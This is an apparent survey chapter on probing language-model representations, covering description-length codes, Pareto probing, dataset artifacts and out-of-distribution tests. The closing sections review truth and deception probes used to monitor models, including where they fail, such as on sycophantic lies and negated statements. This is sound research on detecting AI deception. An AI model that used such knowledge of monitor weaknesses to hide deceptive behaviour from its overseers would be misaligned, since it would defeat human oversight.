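A control task gives two accuracies for each probe but no rule for weighing them against each other. One solution is to measure a probe's errors and its complexity, both in bits, and add them. Another is to keep accuracy and complexity separate and compare the best accuracy each representation allows at every level of complexity.

### Sending the labels as a message

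Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has a set of hidden states and their labels, and a receiver who has only the hidden states. The sender wants to send the labels in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, each label takes log₂ K bits, where K is the number of possible labels, so a yes/no label takes 1 bit and a label chosen from 45 part-of-speech tags takes about 5.5.

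If the sender and receiver both have the same trained probe, most labels take fewer bits to send. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is 0.15 bits at 90% and 3.3 bits at 10%. The total over the dataset is the probe's cross-entropy multiplied by the number of labels. But the receiver doesn't start with the trained probe, so the sender has to transmit that too. The description length, or codelength, is the number of bits for the labels plus the number for the probe.

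A probe that memorizes arbitrary labels can reduce the number of bits needed to encode them, but the probe itself takes many bits to describe. On average, no code for the labels can be shorter than the uncertainty about them that remains once the hidden states are known, so mutual information limits how much a probe can shorten the code. Two representations with the same mutual information can still have very different codelengths if one needs a more complicated probe.

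### The variational code

The most direct method is to send the probe's weights and then the labels. If θ stands for the weights and hᵢ for the hidden state with label yᵢ, the length is:

L = L_param(θ) − Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ)

Voita and Titov used an MLP probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, which has 2,069,000 weights. Sending every weight at full precision, 32 bits each, would take about 66 million bits, while sending all 950,028 training labels with no probe takes a little over 5 million.

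The variational code reduces this cost by sending each weight only as precisely as the predictions require. The sender and receiver agree in advance on a prior α, a probability distribution over weights. Training then produces a second distribution, β, which is narrow for weights that must have a particular value and wide for weights that hardly matter. The codelength is:

L_var = KL(β‖α) − E_{θ∼β} [ Σᵢ log₂ p_θ(yᵢ | hᵢ) ]

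The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the probe. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the labels when the weights are drawn from β. Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A weight that has to be 1, give or take 0.1, takes 3.3 bits to encode, and one that has to be 1, give or take 0.01, takes 6.6 bits. A weight that doesn't affect the predictions can keep its prior distribution and takes no bits.

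The bits-back argument explains why the probe's code length is this short. The sender can pick the exact weights at random from β and use the choice to carry part of another message. The receiver can recover that part, so its bits don't count toward the probe's code length.

Training a probe to minimize L_var automatically balances its accuracy against its complexity. Voita and Titov chose a prior that favors removing whole units, so training also shrinks the network, and a researcher can inspect the architecture that remains.

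### The online code

The online code, also called the prequential code, never transmits the weights. The sender and receiver agree on the probe's form, its random starting weights and its training procedure. The sender transmits a first block of labels without a probe. Both people then train identical probes on that block, and the sender uses the probe to encode the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until no labels are left:

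L_online = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ p_θᵢ(labels tᵢ + 1 to tᵢ₊₁ | their hidden states)

Here tᵢ is the number of labels sent by the end of block i, and θᵢ is the probe trained on those labels. The sum runs from the first block to the second-to-last.

Suppose a researcher wants to compare representations A and B using 1,000 yes/no labels, sent in blocks of 100, 100, 200 and 600.

| Block | Labels | A: bits per label | A: total bits | B: bits per label | B: total bits |
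|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 0.95 | 95 |
| 3 | 200 | 0.3 | 60 | 0.8 | 160 |
| 4 | 600 | 0.2 | 120 | 0.4 | 240 |
| All | 1,000 | | 330 | | 595 |

Both online codes are shorter than the 1,000 bits needed without a probe, but A's is much shorter than B's because the probe learned the property from far fewer examples with A. This is a reason to prefer A even if a probe trained on all 1,000 labels reaches the same final loss, 0.2 bits per label, with either representation.

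Voita and Titov suggest estimating the probe's complexity by subtracting the final loss from the online codelength. The final loss is 200 bits for both representations, so the estimated complexity is 130 bits with A and 395 with B. Their argument in 2020 was informal, but *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that this difference is an upper bound on a description length for the trained weights. The prior in that result is the distribution of weights that the training algorithm tends to produce on the given inputs. Changing the learning rate or the regularization can therefore change the measured complexity, even though no prior appears in the formula.

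The block sizes also affect the result. If the researcher merged the first two blocks and sent 200 labels without a probe, A's code would grow by 50 bits and B's by 5. Researchers should therefore compare representations on the same blocks, in the same order. Early blocks need a well-regularized probe, because a probe that assigns high probability to wrong labels can use more than 1 bit per yes/no label.

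Voita and Titov's blocks ended at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on up to 50% and 100% of the data. This requires training ten probes, but their training sets add up to about the size of the full dataset, so the extra computation is modest. The online code also works with an ordinary probe, while the variational code needs special layers and a different loss. Voita and Titov recommend the online code for convenience and the variational code for inspecting the probe's architecture.

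### What codelength showed about ELMo

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiment with their larger MLP probe. Layer 0 is ELMo's static word vectors, and layers 1 and 2 are contextual. The table gives test accuracy in percent and codelengths in kbits (thousands of bits) for the real tags and the control task.

| Layer | Accuracy, real | Accuracy, control | Variational, real | Variational, control | Online, real | Online, control |
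|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the code for the random tags was longer. At layer 1, the variational code was 85 kbits for the real tags and 470 kbits for the random ones, a much clearer contrast than the 5.6-point difference in accuracy.

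The extra bits went into a larger probe. At layer 1, the pruned probe for real tags kept 664 of its 1,024 inputs, with 55 units in the first hidden layer and 35 in the second. The probe for random tags kept 824 inputs, with 272 and 260 hidden units. That is about 40,000 weights for the real tags and 307,000 for the random ones. Training determined these sizes, whereas Hewitt and Liang had to search for a small probe by hand.

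Voita and Titov also tried ten probe settings, with one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the control task than on the real task in eight of the settings, which they count as wrong rankings. Codelength was shorter for the real task in all ten. The variational code for the real tags stayed between 159 and 163 kbits, so a researcher would have reached the same conclusion with any of these probes.

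Accuracy correctly measured how predictable the labels were. Control accuracy was higher at layer 0 because identifying a word is enough to predict its random tag, while real tags depend partly on context, which layer 0 doesn't contain. The higher control accuracy is misleading only if a researcher reads it as a measure of how simply the representation encodes the labels.

Codelengths varied more across probes for random tags than for real ones. At layer 2, the online code for the control task ranged from 696 to 1,016 kbits, and the two longest codes came from probes with hidden layers of 50 units. Small probes memorize poorly, and their errors lengthen the code. The two tasks ranked in the same order with every probe, though the gap between their codelengths varied.

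Even random tags took far fewer than the 5 million bits needed without a probe, because words repeat. If a corpus contains 40,000 different words and a random tag takes 4 bits, a complete list of tags takes 160,000 bits and covers every occurrence. A short code alone therefore doesn't rule out memorization, so the codelength of a control task is still worth measuring.

Codelength also compared layers more consistently across random seeds. With one seed, the probe's accuracy was 97.48% at layer 1 and 97.31% at layer 2. With another, it was 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order. Codelength was shorter at layer 1 with every seed. Hewitt and Liang's selectivity had been higher at layer 2, where words are harder to identify. Codelength measures how easily a probe can predict the tags by any means, including by identifying the word, so it doesn't show which layer adds more information about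 parts of speech.

### Trained and untrained ELMo

Voita and Titov next compared ELMo with a copy that kept the trained word vectors but had random weights in the layers above. For part-of-speech tags on a larger dataset, layer 1 of the trained network gave 97.8% accuracy with an online code of 192 kbits, while layer 1 of the random network gave 95.7% with 294 kbits. The code for layer 0 was 462 kbits, so even random mixing of neighboring words made tags much easier to predict.

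For labelling constituents (the phrases that make up a sentence), the online code at layer 1 was 570 kbits long with the trained network and 1,081 kbits with the random one. Codelength is most useful when accuracies are close, and here they already differed, at 86.4% for the trained network and 77.6% for the random one.

Voita and Titov report that the two codes agree and that trained representations always have shorter codes than random ones, but their results for coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing) include an exception. At layer 2, the variational code was 56.8 kbits with the trained network and 54.3 with the random one, while the online code was 55 and 65 kbits. The codes also differed on named entities, where the variational code was shorter for layer 1 than for layer 2 (27 kbits against 30), but the online code was slightly shorter for layer 2 (26 against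 27). The codes agree on large differences, but a researcher should compute both before relying on a small one.

### Comparing probes along a frontier

Codelength gives equal weight to each bit used to describe the probe and each bit used to encode the labels. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) don't fix the relative weight of accuracy and complexity. They train many probes on each representation and plot each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe belongs to the Pareto frontier if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate.

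Their main measures of complexity for a linear probe use its weight matrix W. The rank of W is the number of independent weighted sums that the probe computes from the hidden state. The nuclear norm also takes into account how large the weights are. Any matrix can be broken down into separate directions, each with a stretching factor called a singular value. The rank is the number of singular values that aren't zero, and the nuclear norm is their sum:

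‖W‖* = σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + …

To obtain probes of different complexity, Pimentel and colleagues add the nuclear norm to the training loss, multiplied by a number λ:

loss = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | hᵢ) + λ‖W‖*

A larger λ gives a simpler probe, which is usually somewhat less accurate. For each combination of language, task and representation, 50 probes were trained with different values of λ and another 50 with limits on the rank.

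These measures don't apply directly to MLPs, so Pimentel and colleagues also measured complexity by how well a probe can memorize. They shuffled the labels among the training examples, trained a probe with the same architecture on them, and measured its accuracy on those examples. Unlike in a control task, each occurrence of a word gets its own label, so the probe has to fit them one by one. A variant also shuffles the words, so the probe can't use the structure of real sentences to memorize the labels.

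A frontier can be summarized by its hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area under it. Suppose complexity runs from 0 to 1, and one representation has probes with these scores:

| Probe | Complexity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.80 |
| R | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| S | 0.9 | 0.85 |

R is not on the frontier, because Q is simpler and more accurate. The best accuracy is 0.60 for complexity from 0.2 to 0.5, 0.80 from 0.5 to 0.9, and 0.85 from 0.9 to 1.0. The area under the frontier is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.85 = 0.585.

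A second representation might have only two probes on its frontier, one with complexity 0.1 and accuracy 0.50 and the other with complexity 0.7 and accuracy 0.95. Its hypervolume is 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.3 × 0.95, which is also 0.585. The second representation is better for very simple probes and for complex ones, while the first is better in between. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the curve along with the hypervolume.

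The hypervolume needs an upper limit on complexity, because the nuclear norm, which measures a linear probe's complexity, can grow indefinitely. "Pareto Probing" sets the limit at 400 for its linear probes on word-level tasks. A different limit would give more or less weight to complex probes and could change which representation scores highest.

### Easy tasks hide the difference

Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with representations that ignore context, including fastText's static word vectors and a one-hot code that identifies only the word. On part-of-speech tags in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, for any limit on the probe's nuclear norm, either fastText or the one-hot code allowed a more accurate probe than BERT did.

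Taken literally, this would mean that BERT encodes less about parts of speech than a list of words does. Pimentel and colleagues call a similar conclusion nonsensical and attribute it to the task. A lookup table that gives each word its most common tag correctly tagged 83% to 87% of words in these three languages. A very simple probe can do little more than identify the word, and no representation makes this easier than a one-hot code does.

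Their set-up also favored the one-hot code. They implemented it as a vector for each word, trained along with the probe, and kept the other representations fixed. Because the penalty applies only to W, the probe could store what it learned about each word in these vectors without increasing the penalty. This can't explain fastText's results, since its vectors didn't change. But the nuclear norm also depends on the scale of the vectors, because multiplying every coordinate by 10 lets a probe make the same predictions with weights one-tenth as large. Researchers should standardize representations before using the nuclear norm to compare them.

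For a harder task, Pimentel and colleagues used full dependency parsing, in which the probe must identify which word each word in a sentence attaches to. Their probe passes every word's hidden state through two MLPs, one for its role as a head and one for its role as a dependent. It scores each possible pair by multiplying the two outputs with a matrix, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Pimentel and colleagues removed the part of the original parser that reads context, so contextual information had to come from the hidden states.

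The table gives hypervolumes for BERT and fastText. The three complexity measures have different scales, so BERT's hypervolume is comparable to fastText's only under the same measure and task.

| Language | Tags, nuclear norm: BERT | fastText | Tags, rank: BERT | fastText | Parsing, shuffled labels: BERT | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
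| English | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Marathi | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Turkish | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.39 | 0.35 |

Parsing separated BERT from fastText in every language except Marathi, an exception the paper does not explain. Changing the task mattered more than changing the measure. When both tasks used shuffled labels as the measure, the gap between the two models in English was 0.04 for part-of-speech tags (0.79 against 0.75) and 0.17 for parsing.

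Simple probes also did about as well as complex ones on part-of-speech tags, so there was little trade-off to measure. On parsing, more complex probes were clearly more accurate. If the frontier is almost flat, the task is easy, and a researcher should try a harder one before concluding that two representations are equally good.

### Complexity depends on how it is measured

Pimentel and colleagues say that the rank gave a similar trend to the nuclear norm, but in their hypervolumes for part-of-speech tags, the two measures sometimes order fastText and BERT differently. In Finnish, fastText scores 0.90 and BERT 0.86 under the nuclear norm, while fastText scores 0.78 and BERT 0.80 under the rank. The order also reverses in Basque.

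This can happen because rank doesn't depend on the size of the weights. A matrix with singular values of 3, 2 and 0 has rank 2 and a nuclear norm of 5. One with singular values of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 has rank 3 and a nuclear norm of 1.5. The first is simpler by rank and the second by nuclear norm. Either measure can be used, so a claim that one representation needs a simpler probe is incomplete unless it specifies which one was used.

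Codelength has the same weakness. Pimentel and colleagues object that the variational code depends on the prior, and that a researcher could choose a prior to favor a particular probe. Suppose one probe has a single weight of 5 and another has three weights of 1, all with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the first probe takes 20.6 bits to encode and the second takes 10.0. If the prior's standard deviation is 10, the first takes 6.1 bits and the second takes 17.8. Changing the prior reverses which probe has the shorter code, even though the probes and their predictions stay the same.

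The prior matters less with a large dataset if most of the codelength comes from the labels. It matters most for small datasets and close results. The online code avoids the need to choose a prior for the weights, but the codelength then depends on the training procedure instead. Voita and Titov's ten settings offer some reassurance, but they varied only the probe's size and depth, not its prior or learning rate. Repeating the calculation with a second prior or a different training procedure would test how much the result depends on these choices.

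Voita and Titov acknowledge that Blier and Ollivier (2018) found the variational code much worse than the online code at compressing image labels. They speculate that the particular variational method was the cause. A long variational code may therefore reflect a loose bound rather than a complicated property.

### Repeated items in the test data

Voita and Titov turned to description length partly because trained and random networks gave similar accuracies. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that biased test data largely explain this similarity, and they question whether description length is needed at all.

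They examined 17 datasets commonly used for probing and found that many test items also occur in the training data. They reported that a probe could classify 97.11% of part-of-speech tags in the Penn Treebank by memorization. This figure seems too high, since Zhang and Bowman's lookup table scored only 89.9% on the same treebank. It is more likely the share of test words that occur anywhere in the training set, which would still be a large overlap.

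Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed the repeated items and tested probes on what was left, using BERT, RoBERTa and copies of both with random weights. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of MLP probes on BERT after the removal.

| Task and dataset | Trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, Penn Treebank | 84.31 | 48.84 |
| Named entities, OntoNotes | 84.55 | 38.53 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 80.26 | 51.06 |
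| Whether two words are linked, Penn Treebank | 86.72 | 80.05 |

In 11 of the 17 datasets, removing the repeated items hurt probes on random networks more than probes on trained networks. Ordinary accuracy then clearly separated the two kinds of network on most tasks. This is good evidence that repeated words can hide what a network has learned, and it supports splitting data by word, product or whatever else a probe might memorize.

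But the experiment doesn't fully explain Voita and Titov's small gap. The drops that Ray Choudhury and Kalra report imply that, before the removal, MLP probes scored about 97% on trained BERT and 83% on random BERT for Penn Treebank tags. That gap of 14 points was already much larger than the 2 points for ELMo in Voita and Titov's part-of-speech experiment. Their random ELMo kept its trained word vectors, while the random BERT had no trained weights. Those vectors probably account for some of the similarity between the scores for trained and random ELMo.

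Removing repeated items also failed to separate the trained and random networks on some tasks. A linear probe predicting whether two words in the Penn Treebank were linked scored 63.93% on trained RoBERTa and 64.20% on the random copy. An MLP scored 86.19% and 81.17% on the same task, so the choice of probe still mattered after the data had been cleaned.

Ray Choudhury and Kalra also make a theoretical argument. For a simple model with p parameters and a large number n of examples, the model contributes approximately (p/2) log n to the codelength. This term depends on the size of the probe and the dataset but not on the representation, so it should be the same for trained and random networks. The codelengths would then differ only in how well the probe fits the labels, which ordinary cross-entropy already measures.

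The approximation is far too high for Voita and Titov's probes. For their MLP with 2,069,000 weights and 950,028 examples, it gives about 20 million bits, four times what it takes to send the labels with no probe. The codes they measured for the whole task were between 85,000 and 717,000 bits. Most of the MLP's weights were unnecessary, and the number needed depended on the representation and the labels.

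Ray Choudhury and Kalra argue that description length may be unnecessary for some standard datasets, particularly large ones, but they say this is not a general criticism of the method. Removing repeated items tests whether a probe can generalize to new ones, while codelength measures how hard the property is to learn. A researcher could do both in the online code by putting all occurrences of a word in the same block, so that every new block contains only new words.

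### Use on current models

Researchers still use description length, and Barez and colleagues advise considering it alongside simple probes and random baselines. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) report one of the larger applications in *PolyPythias*, which covers 50 training runs of Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. They trained linear probes for seven properties on a weighted combination of all the layers, using the variational code as the loss. They then divided each codelength by that of the untrained model, so a lower ratio means that training made the property easier to extract.

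The ratio began to improve after about 1,000 training steps and settled after about 10,000. On syntactic tasks, it ended at similar values for models of all sizes, although larger models had better classification scores. On semantic tasks such as sentiment, models with more than 100 million parameters ended 5 to 10 percentage points lower than smaller ones. The classification scores alone did not show this difference between syntactic and semantic tasks. The ratio can also change because the untrained model's codelength changes, so it is best to report both codelengths.

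Other recent studies use the online code. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) applies it to features of speech sounds in models that inflect words, and *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to information about gender. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses it to test explanations of which parts of a text a model relied on.

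*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) studies Chronos, a model that forecasts time series. The paper saves memory by updating a single probe with new data mixed with older samples, rather than training a new probe for each block. It also computes a codelength for random labels, since a good probe should compress the real labels but not the random ones. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) extends the online code from probes to fine-tuning, where the number of parameters is a poor measure of how much a model has learned.

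Several studies of larger language models report selectivity instead. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) trained 1,272 MLP probes on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral models. On the base version of Llama 3.1, the probes scored an average of 0.179 on real labels and 0.180 on control labels. Most combinations of task and layer were uninformative, so the averages don't show the few where the probe did much better on the real labels.

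*TypeProbe* (2026) used selectivity to test whether SantaCoder and CodeLlama, two models trained on code, represent the types of variables and functions. Its control accuracy was always close to chance, so its selectivity was essentially its accuracy above chance. Mehrafarin and Konstas also report selectivity as a difference between AUROC scores.

None of these scores has become standard for current language models. Codelengths from different studies are rarely comparable because they depend on the dataset, the blocks and the training procedure. Researchers can help others check a result by publishing the loss on each block along with the total. The block losses show whether one representation has the shorter code because the probe learned faster or because it ended with fewer errors.

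## Testing a probe on data where the correlations change

Researchers usually compute selectivity and description length on test examples from the same source as the training data. If some other feature of those examples is correlated with the label, a probe can rely on that feature and do well on both measures. Detecting such a spurious correlation requires data in which the correlation changes.

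### A cue that predicts 95% of the labels

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to tell false statements from true ones, using equal numbers of each. By accident, 95% of the false statements contain the word "not", compared with 5% of the true ones. The network stores the presence of "not" along one direction in its hidden states.

A linear probe that uses only this direction is about as constrained as a probe can be, and it labels 95% of held-out statements correctly. On a control task it scores close to 50%, because "not" doesn't predict random labels and the probe uses nothing else. Its selectivity is therefore about 45 points. Its description length is also short, since it has very few weights and each label takes about 0.29 bits instead of 1. But if "not" is equally common among the true and false statements in a new test set, accuracy falls to 50%. If the correlation reverses, so that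 95% of true statements contain "not" and 95% of false ones don't, accuracy falls to 5%.

A constraint can push a probe toward the cue even when the hidden state also contains the property. Let h₁ be 3 if the statement contains "not" and −3 if it doesn't, and let h₂ be 1 if the statement is false and −1 if it is true. The average hidden state is (2.7, 1) for false statements and (−2.7, −1) for true ones, so a difference-of-means probe computes 2.7h₁ + h₂. The first term is always 8.1 or −8.1 and the second is 1 or −1, so the probe's answer always follows the cue. An ordinary linear probe, trained long enough without weight decay, would learn to use h₂ and classify every statement correctly. Heavy weight decay would move it back toward the cue.

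Extra capacity isn't a reliable fix either. Only 50 of every 1,000 training examples contradict the cue, and a large MLP can memorize those 50 while using the cue for the rest. It would then score 100% in training but only about 95% on held-out data. A higher-capacity probe helps if the hidden states contain the property in a form that a smaller probe can't read, but they may not. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are properties that no probe, linear or nonlinear, can detect in a practical amount of time.

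Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, points out that any sufficiently rich set of features, even a random one, allows a linear readout, so a linear probe can succeed whether the property dominates the representation or is a small part of something much more complicated. Klindt proposes testing on data from outside the training distribution as one of three ways to distinguish these cases.

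### Designing the test

A researcher can look for spurious correlations in five steps:

1. List the cues that could predict the label, such as length, topic, negation, particular words, the prompt template and the dataset that an example came from.
2. Train classifiers on the text alone, with the same training and test examples as the probe. Word counts are the simplest baseline, and sentence embeddings from another model are usually a stronger one.
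3. Hold out whole datasets, topics or templates, so that the test examples don't share them with the training data.
4. Build a test set in which the cue and the property disagree. For a yes/no cue, include all four combinations of cue and property and report the accuracy on each.
5. Train a tightly constrained probe and a loosely constrained one, and test both on the original and the changed data.

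If both probes lose about the same amount of accuracy, changing the capacity is unlikely to help, and the training data need more variety. If only the loose probe gets worse, it may have memorized details of the training set. If only the tight probe gets worse, its constraint may have prevented it from reading the property, so that it could use only the cue.

Testing a probe on new topics doesn't rule out a shortcut if another cue still predicts the label. In *Rift* (2026), a linear probe trained to detect lies about one subject (geography, science or history) scored a perfect 1.0 on the other two. But every lie came from a prompt that proposed a fiction game, while every honest answer came from a short, direct question. *Rift* acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognize the template and suggests training and testing on different forms of deception.

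Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) got a more convincing positive result from a stricter test in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*. They made damaged copies of 50,000 ordinary sentences by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, and trained linear probes to tell the originals from the copies. They then tested the probes on sentences that linguists had collected to study grammar. Few real errors look like random deletions, so a probe that had only learned to spot the damage should have failed. The probes separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than the language model's own probabilities did. A Gemma-2-9B probe trained on English also beat those probabilities in Swedish (AUROC 0.83 against 0.66) and Chinese (0.67 against 0.58).

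They also tested the probes on pairs of grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility. A probe that reacted to anything unusual would have done well, but these probes did substantially worse than the model's probabilities. Changing something that a probe is supposed to ignore helps to show what it detects.

### What the text alone predicts

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, tested whether hidden states reveal what a user's request will require. Each request has three yes/no properties: whether it needs information from an outside source, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes something in an external system, as a booking does. They trained linear probes on 1,600 requests, using the hidden state at the end of the prompt. Half came from groups that each covered all eight combinations of the properties within one scenario,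 which made it harder to infer the label from the topic.

A language model then wrote 220 misleading requests, and a second model checked them. One request gives the number of cables listed in a report titled "Current Stock" and asks for that number. The title makes a live inventory lookup seem necessary, but the request already contains the answer. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each classifier got all three properties right.

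| Classifier | Ordinary requests | Misleading requests |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B | 94.02 | 60.45 |
| Word counts | 83.26 | 38.64 |
| Sequences of words and characters | 85.98 | 35.91 |
| Sentence embeddings | 84.13 | 37.27 |

The probes' lead over word counts grew from 10.8 points to 21.8, which is good evidence that the hidden states contain information that word counts miss. But the probes also lost 33.6 points, so they probably relied partly on wording. Most of the loss was on the first two properties. The probe for external changes was still right on 97.26% of the requests designed to mislead about that property.

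Probes on three other models scored between 58.18% and 62.27% on the misleading requests. Choo and colleagues used only linear probes, so their results can't show whether an MLP would have scored higher. They describe the misleading set as a targeted stress test, and its scores don't estimate accuracy on ordinary traffic.

A weak baseline can make a probe look better than it is. In *When VLMs Destroy What They Know*, an MLP on CLIP's early layers did about as well as an MLP on word counts, but neither kind of probe matched the linear word-count baseline at any layer. Researchers should compare each probe with the strongest text-only classifier they can train, even if its architecture differs from the probe's.

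A lower score on new data also doesn't prove that a probe relied on a cue, because the new data may contain less information about the property. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, addresses this by placing each score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the best prediction possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best prediction possible from the full input. The share of the gap that the probe recovers is:

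U = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small transformers to combine the results of several scientific studies, each with a reported effect and a known sampling variance. To weight the studies correctly, the network has to infer how much the true effects differ between them. The probe predicted the logarithm of the total weight, and the floor was the R² from predicting it with the sampling variances alone. When Garg changed the data so that sampling variance dominated, the probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, the ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe recovered 78% of the gap between floor and ceiling before the change and 82% after it, so the drop in R² came from the change in the data.

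In the same experiment, the gain from conditional probing roughly halved, which by itself would have suggested that the representation had become worse. The weak point of Garg's method is the ceiling, which researchers can calculate exactly only when they know what process generated the data. For real text they have to estimate it, and too low an estimate makes the probe look better than it is. Garg also computed text-only floors for four influential studies of language models, on geography, Othello, truth and users' demographics, and concluded that the text itself largely explains some of their results.

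### Language proficiency across corpora

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, compared tight and loose probes on familiar and new data. They used 6,049 essays by language learners, from nine corpora in seven languages, each labelled with a proficiency level from A1 (beginner) to C (advanced). They trained three kinds of linear probe and two kinds of MLP on the vectors that seven embedding models produced from the essays. The baseline was a classifier that used only essay length, average sentence length and average word length.

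They measured agreement with the human ratings by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and penalizes large errors more than small ones. When the training and test essays came from the same corpora, the probes averaged 0.587 and the baseline, which used three crude features, scored 0.446. When they held out one corpus at a time, the probes averaged 0.379 and the baseline 0.336, so the probes' advantage shrank from 0.141 to 0.043.

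On familiar corpora, an MLP classifier was the best probe for six of the seven embedding models. On held-out corpora, when each probe was judged by its best layer, some form of linear probe was best for five of the seven. When results were averaged over layers instead, the MLP classifier was best for four models and linear regression for three. The MLP's extra capacity helped fairly consistently on familiar essays but not reliably on new corpora.

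Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes learned features of particular corpora, such as language and topic. This is plausible, but holding out a corpus also changes what the labels mean. In one Portuguese corpus, each student's level comes from the course they attended, while in the Arabic corpus it is the average of three raters' judgments, so even a perfect measure of proficiency would disagree with some labels. In the Italian corpus, 775 of the 806 essays are at two neighboring levels, which leaves little variation for any probe to predict. Some of the decline may therefore occur because the best achievable score is lower on the held-out corpus.

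### Truth probes

Truth probes provide a real example of a reversed cue. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements without "not" and tested them on negated versions. From layer 4 onward, the probes almost perfectly separated true from false statements of the kind they were trained on. But on negated statements, their AUROC in layers 4 to 10 was close to 0, so they almost always gave false statements higher truth scores than true ones.

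A probe would behave this way if it detected whether the main words belong together, as "Paris" and "France" do in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". Probes on middle layers handled the negated statements well. Scores on ordinary statements did not show this difference, so a researcher who chose a layer by those scores alone could easily have picked a bad one.

More varied training data can fix such failures without a more complex probe. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of data they were trained on. Probes trained on any one of five types of truth also worked well on the other four, but they failed to detect sycophantic lies, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Linear probes trained on all the types together performed well on every dataset, so a usable linear direction existed,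 but training on narrower data had not found it.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a larger failure with the same remedy. A probe trained on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, had an AUROC of only 0.18 to 0.47 on HaluEval, another set of correct and incorrect answers. Refitting the probe on HaluEval raised this to 0.99. *The Confidence Manifold* recommends training on several datasets instead of regularizing more heavily. Training on several datasets improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested. For Qwen2-7B, the gains on two other question sets were 31 and 28 points.

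These results weaken the conclusion of *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) that models have no universal representation of truth. The paper inferred this from finding that linear probes for different tasks mostly pointed in different directions and transferred only when their directions were similar. But each probe can use any cues in its own training set, so two probes can point in different directions even if a third direction would work for both tasks. The paper also counts a cosine similarity below 0.5 as nearly orthogonal, though 0.5 corresponds to an angle of only 60°.

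A probe trained on other data can outperform one trained on the target task. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained some probes on simple factual statements and others on 70% of the questions in MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The probes trained on simple statements generally had higher AUROC on the remaining questions.

Most of this work used linear probes alone, but *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* compared several families of probes on medical statements, training them on textbook language and testing them on other styles of writing. An MLP raised the AUROC by 0.037 on average, and in 15 of 16 cases its uncertainty range overlapped with that of the linear probe. On the style furthest from textbook language, a difference-of-means probe beat the trained linear probe by 0.070.

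In the example with "not", the difference of means was the worse choice, so neither method is always safer. The paper suggests that the trained probe was weak because its weight decay made it depend too heavily on textbook language. This explanation is doubtful, because stronger weight decay would have moved the probe toward the difference of means, which did better. The trained probe may instead have fitted details of the textbook style despite the weight decay.

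### Deception probes

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.999 for a linear probe that detected deception in Llama-3.3-70B. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) cites this figure and tests how well similar probes carry over from one kind of deception to another. The experiments used Google's Gemma 3 models and three datasets: factual questions with an instruction to be honest or to lie, role-play that called for deception, and cases in which the model's answer contradicted its apparent belief. The table gives the AUROC of linear probes on the largest, 27-billion-parameter model.

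| Training data | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on role-play | Tested on contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
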